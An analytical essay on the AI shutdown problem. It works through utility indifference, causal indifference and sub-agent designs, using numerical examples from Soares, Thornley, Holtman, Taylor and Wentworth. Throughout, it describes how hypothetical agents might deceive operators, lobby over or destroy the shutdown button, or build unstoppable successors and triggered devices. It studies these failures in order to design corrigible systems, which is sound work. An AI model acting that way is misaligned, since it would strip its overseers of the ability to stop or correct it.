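Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert robot, whose rewards count only if a human checks the attendee's age, is much worse placed to tell whether A has happened. If the robot gives a wristband to someone who looks adult and nobody corrects it, the probability that a human checked falls from 1 per cent to 2/299, or about 0.67 per cent. If the robot asks for identification itself, the wristband is always right, so a human check would change nothing and the probability stays at exactly 1 per cent. The robot can't build a useful detector for A from this evidence alone, but a camera pointed at the human checker would solve the problem.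 Apart from the cost, a conditioned objective gives the robot no reason not to install one.

An agent that can build a detector may not benefit from having one. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of methods that combine machine learning with causal models, summarises two concepts. A variable has value of information if a decision-maker would benefit from knowing it before deciding, and it has a response incentive if it influences an optimal agent's decisions. Under a fully conditioned objective, A has neither, because A is true in every world that counts. When only the penalty depends on A, A has both. Knowing whether A happened is worth up to 0.396 to an agent in Alice's position, if it can make a robot act on the answer.

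Detectors make two kinds of mistake, and they matter to very different degrees. A false alarm, in which the detector misses A and reports not-A, makes the switching robot expansive in a world where the penalty applies. If this happens in a fraction f of the worlds where A is true, and Alice again averages the penalty, the robot's score is

0.996 − 9.996f.

The switching robot therefore beats the careful one as long as f is below about 4 per cent. The opposite mistake, reporting A when A has failed, only makes the robot careful when it needn't be. A detector that never gave a false alarm but detected only a tenth of the failures of A would still gain Alice about 0.04. With a fully conditioned objective, false alarms have no benefit to offset them. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would cut the switching robot's score from 0.6 to 0.504, and Alice would rather have no detector.

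### Why Alice would not do the same thing itself

Alice wouldn't need a robot if it were willing to become expansive once the correct y-coordinate arrived. Whether it is willing depends on when it calculates the penalty. Suppose again that only the penalty depends on A, and that one scrambled message in a thousand becomes the correct y-coordinate by chance.

If Alice recalculates after the coordinate arrives, the only worlds left where A happens are the lucky accidents. Expansive behaviour in those worlds incurs the full penalty of 10, so Alice stays careful and scores 0.6. But before the message arrives, Alice considers all the worlds where A happens. A robot that turns expansive when it sees a correct coordinate will do so in only one in a thousand of them, so the average penalty is 0.01 and the score is about 0.986. Alice therefore has a reason to build, in advance, a robot that will do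 what Alice would later refuse to do.

Armstrong and Levinstein warn about this sort of instability in general terms. In their view, an agent whose goal is not a utility function will try to change that goal if it can, and building a successor with a different goal is one way to do so. An agent that chose a complete plan at the start and stuck to it would be more consistent but no safer, because it could include the switch in its own plan and would not need the robot.

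The way designers write their restrictions also affects how much more an artifact can do than its maker. A rule that Alice must not connect to the internet doesn't restrict Alice's robot. A penalty on changes to the world covers the robot's effects as well as Alice's, which is an advantage of low-impact designs, but a penalty conditioned on A covers both only if A happens.

### Other reasons to behave well

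An objective may also give the agent a reason to behave harmlessly when A fails. The impact penalty would normally provide that reason. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, describes low impact as the "do nothing else" part of a request, meaning that the agent should do the task and leave everything else as it is. Conditioning the penalty on A removes that part of the request when A fails, which is the situation the robot is likely to be in.

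*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) uses a simulated car factory to show that adding another term to the objective can help. The agent that runs the factory should stop production when people press a button. It can build a second assembly line that makes only petrol cars and is run by one of two types of sub-agent. One type stops when the main agent signals it to, and the other carries on. Without the extra term, the agent is indifferent about building the type that doesn't stop, much like Alice with a fully conditioned objective. Adding the term keeps the agent from building that type, but also gives it a weak incentive to lobby.

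*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) takes a more general approach. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it, but a corrigible agent is of little use if it replaces itself with a more capable one that isn't. The paper therefore modifies the agent's goal to cover every agent descended from the original, so that each new agent passes corrigibility on. The modification does not reduce performance as long as nobody asks for an update. The analysis assumes that the actions that create non-corrigible agents are known. To do the same for Alice, designers would have to recognise which of its actions amount to building a switching robot, which could be hard if the robot looks like an ordinary one until Bob's answer arrives.

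### Objections to the argument

Armstrong suggested one reason for optimism when he described the flaw. Alice can't predict every situation its robot will meet, so it can't give the robot a list of instructions. It has to make the robot safe in general, and such a robot will probably also be safe when A fails. This seems reasonable for a fully conditioned objective, where Alice gains nothing by making an exception.

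But the robot only has to cope with the surprises that are likely under A. *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* acknowledges that an AI can behave well on average and still fail in circumstances that almost never arise under the assumption, some of which may be common when the assumption is false. Meeting Bob's robot is one such circumstance. The objection is even weaker if only the penalty depends on A. Alice could then design a robot with generally safe habits and one exception, which would gain her 0.396.

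Complexity might also protect people, since a detector and a second set of behaviours take effort to build. With a fully conditioned objective, even a tiny amount of extra effort is enough to make Alice choose a robot without them. But the simplest robot isn't always safe. Suppose that sensors for avoiding other robots would reduce u by 0.01. Bob's robot stays switched off in the worlds that count, so Alice leaves the sensors out, and its robot may crash into Bob's the first time they meet. Alice's robot has no trigger or second set of behaviours, but it is dangerous because it lacks those sensors. When only the penalty depends on A, complexity protects people only if the extra effort outweighs what Alice gains from the switching robot.

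Armstrong's remark that a failure would come from missing optimisation pressure, not from bad pressure, is also meant to be somewhat reassuring. If nothing pushes the robot towards harm, most of the things it might do when A doesn't happen are useless and few are catastrophic. An AI is much more likely to build a robot that drives in circles by accident than one that starts a war. I think this is right about the choice between robots under a fully conditioned objective, but it doesn't apply to deals like the Ponzi scheme, which Alice has a positive reason to make. It also doesn't fit the design Armstrong was discussing, in which the AI's objective is to get its coordinate right whether or not A happens. If the restrictions on the robot's goals fail, that AI gains from every high-impact step that makes success more likely.

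That pressure is stronger the more a careful robot leaves undone. Aiming a laser is a narrow job, and a careful robot might already manage u = 0.99. A perfect switching robot could then add at most 0.99 × 0.01, or just under 0.01. A robot that switched when it saw the correct y-coordinate, with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, would score 0.9899, slightly less than the careful robot. Alice would have to add a second check, such as whether Bob's computer is giving off heat, to make the switching robot worth building. If the job were to make as many paperclips as possible, a careful robot would leave far more undone, so even a poor detector could be worth using.

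## Shutdown buttons and successors that ignore them

Designers can also apply a conditioned objective to a shutdown button. Let A be the event that nobody presses it. The designers want an AI to work normally if A happens and to stop if it doesn't, and they want to decide for themselves whether to press the button. But an agent can achieve more of almost any goal by staying on, so it has a reason to disable the button or talk people out of pressing it.

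Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called this the shutdown problem. Armstrong was one of the four authors, and the other three worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California. They set out five requirements for the agent's utility function:

1. It must give the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It must not give the agent an incentive to prevent a press.
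3. It must not give the agent an incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It must give the agent an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

### Why a fixed reward for shutting down fails

The obvious design gives the agent its normal utility, N, if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward, c, for shutting down if somebody does. The agent can influence whether people press the button, so A is riggable and the size of c matters a lot.

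Suppose an agent expects N to be 10 and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the button will be pressed, in which case its utility is c. Deceiving its operators would cut that chance to 10 per cent but reduce N by 1. Honesty has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c, and deception has 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, so the agent prefers deception if c is below 7.75. If it could instead give up 1 unit of N to raise the chance of a press to 90 per cent, it would do so if c were above 10.25. To prevent both kinds of manipulation, the designers have to set c between these limits. If manipulation reduced N by only 0.1, the safe range would shrink to between 9.775 and 10.025. The right value can also change over time. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown may then win the lottery, which gives it much more to lose.

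Other kinds of agent have the same difficulty. Thornley (2024) proved three theorems in *The shutdown problem* that also apply to agents that don't maximise expected utility. The first covers agents that meet six conditions, such as having transitive preferences and thinking at least one step ahead. If such an agent prefers what happens if the button isn't pressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press, and if it prefers what happens after a press, it will try to cause one.

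The second theorem suggests that a useful agent will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. Its run can be short or long, and it can find between zero and five facts in either. Among runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent can compare every pair of options, it can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs. The third theorem shows that a patient agent will sometimes give up some progress toward its goal now to control the button later.

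*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the first theorem and asks whether it makes shutdown catastrophically difficult, given that many agents plausibly think they can do more good by staying on. Thornley defines a shutdownable agent as one that shuts down when people want it to, which is narrower than the 2015 requirements. The theorems are only about the button, so an agent to which none of the three applied could still build a machine with no off switch.

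An agent can avoid this result only by violating at least one of the conditions. Thornley's later proposal drops the condition that the agent can compare every pair of options. Utility indifference, the idea behind Armstrong's detonator example, violates the condition that an agent's preference between two options must not depend on which other options it has.

### The compensating term

An indifferent agent receives compensation for whatever it loses through a press. Soares and colleagues studied a version with a simple timeline. The agent takes an action a, people either press the button or don't, and the agent then takes a second action. Write S for a utility function that rewards shutting down properly. The agent's utility is

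- N, if A happens
- S + f(a), if A fails

where

f(a) = E[N | A, a] − E[S | not-A, a].

The first part of f(a) adds what the agent would have expected to get if nobody had pressed the button. The second part subtracts what it expects to get from shutting down, so it has no reason to seek a press either. The second action can't change f(a), so after a press the agent maximises S and shuts down.

Before the press, the agent's expected utility is

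P(A)·E[N | A, a] + P(not-A)·(E[S | not-A, a] + f(a)) = E[N | A, a].

This is a fully conditioned objective. The agent chooses its first action as if it were maximising N and were sure that nobody would press the button. Unlike the constant in Armstrong's false thermodynamic miracle, the compensation changes with the agent's prospects, so the agent won't give up anything just to make a press more or less likely.

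The agent can still gain by influencing when the button is pressed. In an example from Soares and colleagues, N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent expects 10. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit to doing something destructive after any disappointing outcome, so that people would press the button. Causal versions of indifference, which treat the button as set from outside, aim to remove this incentive.

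### Why the agent leaves out the off switch

The compensating term also removes any reason to keep successors stoppable. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is starting a construction project and writing the software for its heavy machinery. It could write software that halts the machines safely after the shutdown button is pressed. Suppose the extra programming reduces N from 100 to 99, and S is 0 if all the machines halt and −1,000 if they keep running.

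| Software | N if nobody presses | S after a press | Compensation f | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a stop control | 99 | 0 | 99 − 0 = 99 | 99 |
| Without a stop control | 100 | −1,000 | 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 | 100 |

The runaway machines lower the agent's S by 1,000 units, but the compensation offsets the whole loss. The agent is one unit better off without the stop control whether or not anyone presses the button, so it leaves the control out. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however small the saving and however large the harm. If leaving out the control saved nothing, the agent would be indifferent.

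Machinery like this effectively exploits the same loophole as Alice's switching robot, because the harm occurs only in worlds where A fails. It is not strictly a triggered artifact, since it has no detector for A, whereas the stoppable machinery does. Nobody could tell the two kinds of machinery apart by watching them work before a press. Tests on the agent wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the agent does shut down when someone presses the button.

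Designers could add a penalty for building machines that don't stop. Soares and colleagues doubt that this would work, because the agent would still gain from such machines and would look for ones that the penalty's definition didn't cover. They consider the search itself a sign of bad design, whether or not it finds anything.

They also found that two of their requirements conflict. An agent that acts exactly like a maximiser of N until someone presses the button can't give up any N to keep its successors stoppable. Designers therefore have to let the agent give up some N. But if they tell it to preserve shutdown however much N it loses, it might waste resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

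### The car factory

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, by Koen Holtman, tests a modified compensating term in the simulated car factory. In each of 25 time steps, the agent can make ten petrol cars, make ten electric cars or do nothing. It can also make nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby people to press the button earlier or later. A petrol car earns 2 before the press and −2 after it, while an electric car always earns 1. If the agent doesn't lobby, people press the button at the end of the sixth step.

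Without correction, the agent lobbies to delay the button press whenever lobbying has any effect. Raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2 stops the lobbying. At 1.5 the agent still lobbies for a delay, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier press.

Holtman instead has the agent calculate the compensation at the moment of the press:

f = (what an agent with the old rewards could earn from here) − (what an agent with the new rewards could earn from here).

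With this term, the agent makes petrol cars for six steps without lobbying and then switches to electric ones. If it has the chance in the sixth step, it stops production to install equipment for making petrol cars faster, even though people press the button at the end of that step and it never uses the equipment. The simulated agent knows exactly when the press will come, but this doesn't affect what it invests in.

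The agent can also build the second assembly line for petrol cars, with either a stoppable or an unstoppable sub-agent in charge. Both kinds cost the same, and the stoppable kind halts one step after the main agent signals it to. The simulation gave these results:

| Main agent | Which second line it builds | Does it lobby? |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | Stoppable | Yes, for a later press |
| Full compensation | Either, with no preference | No |
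| Full compensation plus a penalty term | Stoppable | No |
| 90 per cent of the compensation | Stoppable | Yes, weakly, for a later press |

Both the penalty term and the reduced compensation can make a compensated agent choose the stoppable line, but only the reduced compensation makes it lobby. The penalty term subtracts 10,000 whenever an agent with the new rewards could earn less than 5 if it took over at that point. An unstoppable line triggers the penalty because its ten petrol cars lose 20 per step after the press, while the main line's ten electric cars earn only 10.

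The penalty depends on the new rewards, which count finished cars, so a sub-agent that makes only petrol engines could carry on forever without triggering it. Holtman expects a capable agent to want control over its sub-agents anyway, since it can't be sure what it will need them to do later. But this argument is about what is usually useful, and an agent might make an exception for a machine it never expected to redirect. It can also be unclear what stopping a sub-agent should involve. For example, the agent might subsidise a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines for its cars. After the button is pressed, the agent would probably stop the subsidy, but it isn't obvious that it should close the club or stop the members from starting another with their own money.

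### Does the agent prefer the unstoppable machine?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disputed Holtman's result in the comments on his post *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024). He argued that an agent with full compensation prefers unstoppable successors rather than being indifferent about them. Before the button is pressed, the agent acts as if it will go on valuing petrol cars afterwards. A successor that stops making them after the press does worse by that standard than one that continues.

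A commenter defended the original result. In the simulation, the agent was indifferent with the compensation alone and clearly chose the stoppable line with the penalty term, so if Wentworth was right, the program had to contain a bug or misrepresent the problem. The commenter offered to code any counterexample Wentworth could describe.

In an example Wentworth described, the agent builds one of two machines at the start and makes no choices after that. The first machine produces a petrol car in every step forever. The second does the same until someone presses the button, then produces electric cars from then on.

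This case is simple enough to work out by hand. The simulation discounts each step by a factor of 0.9, so earning 1 unit in every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. From the press onwards, petrol cars are therefore worth 20 under the old rewards and −20 under the new ones, while electric cars are worth 10 under both. Before the press, the two machines do the same thing, so only the later steps matter. The table also includes a third machine, which works like Holtman's stoppable line and switches to electric cars when the main agent signals it to. (It assumes that the signal arrives immediately.)

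| Machine | Earned after the press | Compensation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the button | −20 | 20 − (−20) = 40 | 20 |
| Reads the button itself | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 |
| Waits for the agent's signal | 10 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 20 |

Wentworth is right about the two machines in the example. The agent prefers the one that ignores the button, by 10 units at the time of the press, or by about 5.3 units measured at the start if the press comes after six steps. The simulation is also right, because it compares a different pair. The machine that ignores the button and the one that waits for a signal tie at 20.

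The difference comes from the first part of the compensation, which is what an agent with the old rewards could earn after the press. That agent would never send the stop signal, so the machine that waits for one would keep making petrol cars worth 20. The machine that reads the button would make electric cars worth only 10, whichever rewards the agent has, because the button is already down. A one-step delay in the signal wouldn't break the tie, because it would reduce the earnings from 10 to 7 and raise the compensation from 10 to 13.

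It also matters whether the compensation is calculated as if nobody pressed the button. The 2015 formula's is, because its first part is conditioned on A. Nobody presses the button in those worlds, so all three machines make petrol cars throughout and total 20. An agent with that formula would be indifferent between Wentworth's two machines if they cost the same. Holtman's formula leaves the button pressed and changes only the agent's rewards. Holtman warns that it isn't completely accurate to say such an agent believes nobody will ever press the button, because its knowledge of the press affects its choices in some corner cases, one of which Wentworth found.

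Holtman had good reasons for leaving the button pressed. The factory agent can predict the press with certainty, which gives A a probability of zero and leaves the 2015 formula undefined. Calculating the compensation after the press also removes the agent's profit from using an arm to press the button. In the simulation, a gamble produces 20 cars if the agent wins and none if it loses, and an arm presses the button after a loss. An agent with a version of the 2015 formula took the gamble even with a 30 per cent chance of winning. With Holtman's formula, the agent ignored the arm and rejected the gamble when the chance of winning was below one half. But leaving the button pressed also gives the agent a reason to avoid machines that obey the button directly.

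### Whether the repairs cover machines that read the button

With the figures in the table, reducing the compensation to 90 per cent makes the agent prefer the stoppable machine that waits for a signal, which totals 10 + 9 = 19, to the machine that ignores the button, which totals −20 + 36 = 16. It also gives the agent a small reason to delay the press, because the agent makes petrol cars worth 20 if nobody presses the button. The agent would still prefer the machine that ignores the button to the one that reads it, which still totals only 10. The designers could remove that preference only by cutting the compensation to 75 per cent or less, which would strengthen the incentive to lobby.

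The penalty term does better. The arithmetic suggests that an agent with this term would choose the machine that reads the button, although Wentworth suspected, with less confidence, that this agent would also choose the machine that ignores it. The machine that ignores the button would earn −20 under the new rewards, which is below the threshold of 5, so the agent would incur the penalty in every step forever. The machine that reads the button earns 10 after the press and avoids the penalty from then on. The agent would give up 10 units to avoid such a large penalty.

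However, the penalty can create a new problem before the button is pressed. With six steps to go, the button-reading machine would still make six more petrol cars, so the prospects of an agent with the new rewards would be 30 × 0.9⁶ − 20, or about −4, which is also below the threshold. The main agent would therefore incur the penalty until shortly before the press, and it would have a strong reason to lobby for an earlier press if it could.

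The defence also relied on a proof in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* that the agent has an incentive to protect the part of its own goal that applies after someone presses the button. Wentworth expected to find a mistake in the proof. But the proof is about an agent that edits its own goal, and Wentworth's example is about an agent that builds a separate machine.

Suppose the agent makes the cars itself, one per step, and considers editing its goal so that it will keep making petrol cars after the press. It would then earn −20. The compensation would be only 20 − 10 = 10, because its second part assumes an agent whose new rewards are intact, and that agent would switch to electric cars. The total would be −10, compared with 20 if the agent left its goal alone. The compensation does make up for the damage from a separate machine. An agent with intact rewards couldn't stop the machine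 either, so both parts of the calculation include it.

### A device that responds to a hypothetical agent

Holtman also found that the agent can use a triggered artifact to inflate its compensation. The second part of the formula refers to a hypothetical agent that has only the new rewards. The real agent never becomes that agent, because even after a press its reward function contains the old rewards, the new ones and the compensation. So the agent could build a device that inspects the reward function stored in its own computer and sabotages electric car production if it finds only the new rewards.

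The device would go off in the calculation but never in the real factory. With the same figures, the agent would still earn 10 from electric cars after the press, while the hypothetical agent would earn nothing. The compensation would rise from 20 − 10 = 10 to 20 − 0 = 20, and the total from 20 to 30. The agent can collect the extra 10 units only if someone presses the button, and they are worth more the sooner the press happens. In the simulation, an agent that could build such a device did so and then lobbied for an earlier press.

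Holtman first considered shielding the agent's computer and surrounding it with noise so that no device could read the reward function. This might fail with an agent that understood physics imperfectly. If the agent wrongly believed that a device could read the function through the shielding, it would still build the device, because its choice depends only on its own calculation of the rewards. Holtman's improved design therefore changes that calculation. The hypothetical agent still acts on the new rewards, but its computer stores the same function as the real agent's, so the device has no difference to detect.

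## Designs that treat the button as set from outside

An agent with utility indifference plans as if nobody will press the shutdown button, so it has no reason to keep its machines stoppable. Causal indifference makes the agent plan for both cases. The agent supposes that some outside force holds the button up, then that an outside force pushes it down, and picks the plan with the best combined score. Jessica Taylor developed the method at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, write its objective as

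E[N | do(A)] + E[S | do(not-A)].

A is still the event that nobody presses the button, and N and S are the normal and shutdown utilities. Each term fixes the button's position, so the agent gains nothing by changing it.

The construction project from *Corrigibility* comes out differently under this objective, with the same figures:

| Software | N under do(A) | S under do(not-A) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
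| With a stop control | 99 | 0 | 99 |
| Without a stop control | 100 | −1,000 | −900 |

Nothing compensates the agent for the runaway machines, so it gives up the 1 unit and writes the control. The objective also works when one of the options is Wentworth's machine that reads the button, which an agent with Holtman's formula avoids. All three car-making machines earn 20 under do(A). Under do(not-A), the machine that ignores the button earns −20 and the other two earn 10. The sums are 0 for the machine that ignores the button and 30 for each of the other two, so the agent picks one of those two, both of which can be stopped.

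### The claim about unstoppable sub-agents

Carey and Everitt conclude that causally indifferent agents do not create sub-agents that resist shutdown. Their model has one decision before a human's request to shut down and one after it. The request corresponds to the button, and the system counts as shut down only if all its sub-agents have shut down too. The variable S is 0 if the system is shut down and −k otherwise.

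The proof works by making k large. Suppose N always lies between −100 and 100, and some plan has a 1 per cent chance of leaving a sub-agent running after a request. That plan scores at most 100 − 0.01k, while a plan that always obeys scores at least −100, so any k above 20,000 makes the obedient plan better. The proof requires only that one obedient plan exists. The matching result for utility indifference has a much stronger requirement, that the agent can still obey no matter what it chose to do first.

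The size of k matters when an agent can build triggered artifacts. Suppose the construction machines halt if the button goes down by itself, but keep running if a person has just reached for it. In reality a person reaches for the button before every press, so the machines would never halt. Under do(not-A), however, the button goes down whether or not anyone has reached for it. If people reach for it in one case in 2,000, the machines fail to halt only in those cases, and with a penalty of 1,000 the expected penalty is 0.5. An agent that saved 1 unit by building such machines would therefore build them. Designers would have to raise the penalty above 2,000 to stop it.

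The proof also assumes that the agent's best plan leaves the human able to recognise when to ask for a shutdown, and that shutting down does no harm. Carey and Everitt give an example in which the first assumption fails. The human wants a shutdown half the time, but may fail to ask for one if the agent manipulates them. Causal indifference removes only one motive for manipulating people, and this agent has another, because manipulation earns it a reward that doesn't depend on the request. The agent therefore manipulates the human and then obeys whatever they say. The human's expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than if the agent had shut down.

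### Ignoring effects through one channel

*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* weights the two terms of the objective, multiplying the first by a constant q and the second by 1 − q. When q is close to 1, the objective is a variant of utility indifference, and the old problem returns. In the construction example, the agent leaves out the stop control once q exceeds about 0.999, because the weighted saving of 1 unit is then larger than the weighted loss of 1,000.

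An older method lets the agent's own plan determine the weights. Taylor and Olah, in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, score an alternative plan d′ against the plan d that the agent is following:

v(d′) = P(A | d)·E[U | do(A), d′] + P(not-A | d)·E[U | do(not-A), d′].

Here U is the agent's whole utility function, covering both cases. The current plan d determines how likely a press is, and the alternative plan d′ determines everything else. A plan is optimal if no alternative scores higher than the plan itself. When the agent considers switching plans, it therefore ignores how the switch would affect the button.

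Taylor and Olah illustrate this with an AI that has four options. Its utility depends on what it does and on whether anyone or anything presses the button:

| Action | Utility if the button stays up | Utility if the button goes down | What really happens to the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 0 | 10 | Stays up |
| Press the button, then shut down | 0 | 5 | Goes down |
| Make 10 paperclips | 10 | 0 | Goes down |
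| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | 9 | 0 | Stays up |

No single action is optimal. If the AI plans to destroy the button, for example, the button stays up, and the AI would do better to make 10 paperclips. If it plans to make 10 paperclips, the button goes down, and the AI would do better to shut down at once. The only solution is to choose at random between making 10 paperclips and shutting down, with equal chances. Those two actions then score 5 each, while destroying the button scores 4.5 and pressing it scores 2.5.

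The AI leaves the button alone, but loses a lot of real utility by doing so. Its real utility is 0 whether it shuts down, in which case nobody presses the button, or makes paperclips, in which case somebody does. Destroying the button would have given it a real utility of 9.

In a longer version, the AI has ten steps, and people press the button once it has made eight paperclips. Its utility is the number of paperclips if nobody presses the button, and the number of steps it spends shut down if somebody does. Taylor first suggested a mixture of plans that make seven or eight paperclips, but an AI following it could improve its score by working until it saw the button pressed. In a commenter's corrected solution, the AI has a 5/9 chance of working until people stop it and a 4/9 chance of shutting down immediately. This scores about 5.6 by the method's own measure, but its real expected utility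 is about 1.1.

*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* suggests making the ignored variable artificially independent of the agent's action. Somebody then has to choose a fixed probability for each button position. In the game with four options, an AI told to assume a 30 per cent chance of a press would always make 10 paperclips, and one told to assume 70 per cent would always shut down. The AI no longer has to randomise, but its behaviour depends heavily on the chosen probabilities.

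### Ignoring signs that a press is coming

Cutting the link between the agent and the button also cuts the link between the button and its warning signs. A commenter on Taylor and Olah's post gave an example in which an AI watches a fair coin land and then makes either a staple or a paperclip. The button then goes down if the coin landed heads and stays up if it landed tails. The AI's utility is α for a paperclip if the button goes down, β for a staple if it stays up, and 0 otherwise.

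An AI that understood the coin would make paperclips after heads and staples after tails. But under the method of ignoring one channel, a plan's score is

½·α·P(paperclip) + ½·β·P(staple),

and the coin doesn't appear in it. Taking α = 3 and β = 2 gives these results:

| Plan | Score | Real expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always make a paperclip | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always make a staple | 1 | 1 |
| Paperclip after heads, staple after tails | 1.25 | 2.5 |
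| Staple after heads, paperclip after tails | 1.25 | 0 |

The AI always makes paperclips. The plan that is right every time gets the same score as the plan that is wrong every time, since both make equal numbers of staples and paperclips. The AI knows that the coin landed tails, but it imagines an outside force moving the button independently of the coin.

Another commenter thought this was correct behaviour, because the coin matters only through its effect on the button, and the designers had asked the AI to ignore such effects. That is a fair reading of the method, but designers of a shutdown button also want the AI to respond to signs that the button is about to be pressed. If people saw an AI behaving badly and visibly reached for the button several steps before pressing it, a well-designed AI would take this as a sign that something was wrong and start shutting down safely. An AI built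 with this method would carry on until the button was pressed. Taylor reportedly knew of a version that responds to such signs, but it isn't reflectively consistent, meaning that the agent would have reason to change how it makes decisions.

### Bad bets and a second attempt to stop the AI

Ignoring the same link makes the agent easy to exploit. Suppose someone offers the AI a bet that pays 1 unit if people reach for the button and it stays up, and costs a million units if they reach for it and it goes down. N counts only worlds where the button stays up, so if S places no value on money, the AI accepts the bet and loses a million units whenever people press the button. This is the first problem in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. The bet resembles the deals Alice makes in the asteroid example.

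The second problem the post describes is more dangerous. Under do(A), people may try to press the button, find that it won't move, and use bombs instead. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that they try, and that bombs would reduce N from 100 to 50. The AI then expects to lose 5 units of N under do(A), and would give up almost that much to prevent the bombing, for instance by manipulating people psychologically. It has this incentive because do(A) stops people from affecting the button but not from affecting everything else. Telling people never to use bombs would remove the incentive, though the post describes this as brittle and unrealistic.

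### Two sub-agents with vetoes

Wentworth and David Lorell proposed a different use of intervention in 2024. They wanted an agent that would respond to the button without manipulating it, and build only successors that did the same. In their two-step model, the AI acts, people press the button or don't, and the AI sees the result and acts again.

The AI contains two sub-agents, which can be called the worker and the stopper. Both maximise expected utility:

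- The worker maximises E[N | do(A), observations].
- The stopper maximises E[S | do(not-A), observations].

Each sub-agent has a veto over every action. If they don't agree, the AI takes a default action, such as doing nothing. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the sub-agents reason very well, can negotiate and make binding contracts, and can both do better than the default in at least some cases.

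The worker acts as if the button will certainly stay up, and the stopper acts as if it will certainly go down. They can therefore agree that the worker will control the second action if the button stays up and the stopper will control it if the button goes down. Each expects complete control, because it gives up control only in the case it treats as impossible. Once the button's position is settled, the AI pursues only the goal that fits that position.

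The vetoes are meant to keep that choice open. In the construction example, doing nothing gives the stopper an S of 0. It vetoes the software without a stop control, which gives it −1,000, but not the software with one. If even stoppable machines made a shutdown slightly messier, with an S of −0.1, the stopper would veto those too, and the AI would never do any work. Designers therefore have to define S so that the stopper can score higher than it would if the AI did nothing. One commenter suggested adding an option to do nothing and give the stopper an extra point. The sub-agents could then agree to use this option after a press, which would bring the stopper's total to 0.9 for stoppable machines but only to −999 for unstoppable ones.

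Another commenter worried that the stopper would block long-term investments, such as one that costs 1 unit now and returns 10 units in every later step. The stopper is sure that a press will come before any return, so it might consider only the cost. Wentworth replied that this depends on S, which doesn't have to include the same costs and benefits as N.

The proposal has other unsolved problems. One sub-agent could threaten to veto everything unless it got more control. The sub-agents could also try to escape the arrangement or destroy each other. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their design gives the AI no reason to keep the button working for its operators, or to keep the operators alive.

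### Why conditioning rewards joint manipulation

Wentworth and Lorell argued that neither sub-agent would try to influence the button, but called this their least certain claim. One commenter thought it was false. Suppose somebody has entered the AI in a paperclip lottery. If the AI wins, it gets a great many paperclips and control of the button. The commenter's example has three equally likely scenarios:

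| Scenario | N | S |
|---|---|---|
| People press the button | 0 | 0 |
| People leave the button alone | 0 | 0 |
| The AI gains control of the button | 6 | −6 |

The sub-agents have to decide in advance whether the AI will press the button in the last scenario. If it will press the button, conditioning on A leaves only the scenario in which people leave the button alone, so the worker expects 0. Conditioning on not-A leaves the other two scenarios, so the stopper expects (0 − 6)/2 = −3. If the AI won't press it, the worker expects (0 + 6)/2 = 3, and the stopper expects 0.

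Both therefore gain 3 units by agreeing to leave the button up, although the agreement doesn't make any scenario better or worse. It only moves the lottery win from the worlds the stopper counts to the worlds the worker counts.

Wentworth replied that the commenter had used ordinary conditioning instead of intervention. Under do(A), something outside the system holds the button up in all three scenarios, and each keeps its probability of one third. The worker therefore expects (0 + 0 + 6)/3 = 2 whatever the AI would have done with the button. Under do(not-A), the stopper expects −2 either way, so neither gains from the agreement. The commenter accepted the correction.

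The same reasoning addresses a worry about outcome pumps. An outcome pump is an imaginary machine that grants a wish by ruling out every future in which the wish doesn't come true. An agent conditioned on A can use the shutdown button as an outcome pump. In *Corrigibility*, it does this by building an arm that presses the button whenever a coin lands tails. Under do(A), the arm still swings after tails, but the button doesn't move. The agent still counts the worlds with tails, so it gains nothing from the arm and won't use any resources to build it. Wentworth expected the design to have the usual weaknesses of causal reasoning instead, for example when another party predicts the agent's decisions and acts on the prediction.

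Intervention doesn't make the AI want people to be able to reach the button. Each sub-agent's plans depend entirely on the button's position, so both want the AI to read that position accurately, and people could interfere by cutting the wires or standing in front of the camera. The commenter who had raised the lottery example pointed out that both sub-agents might like the button to be in a high-security vault, surrounded by sensors and with nobody inside. No person could then press the button, even if the AI would respond to it perfectly.

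Bets with outsiders also remain a problem. Wentworth's first idea for fixing this was to add a sub-agent that uses ordinary beliefs and cares only about making money in the AI's internal betting markets. The sub-agent would correct the AI's odds, but Wentworth didn't know whether it would also bring back a motive to influence the button.

### A successor that reads the button once

The contract between the sub-agents can be a triggered artifact. One commenter imagined them agreeing to build a successor that checks the button in the first round, and from then on pursues N if it was up or S if it was down. The worker is sure the button will be up and the stopper is sure it will be down, so each expects the successor to pursue that sub-agent's goal forever.

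If the actual chance of a press in the first round is 1 per cent, the successor will work for N permanently 99 per cent of the time. Later presses then matter to it only as a threat to N, so it has a reason to destroy the button. The stopper doesn't object because this happens only in worlds it ignores. Intervention keeps the sub-agents from manipulating the button's first reading, but it gives the stopper no reason to care what happens after an "up" reading.

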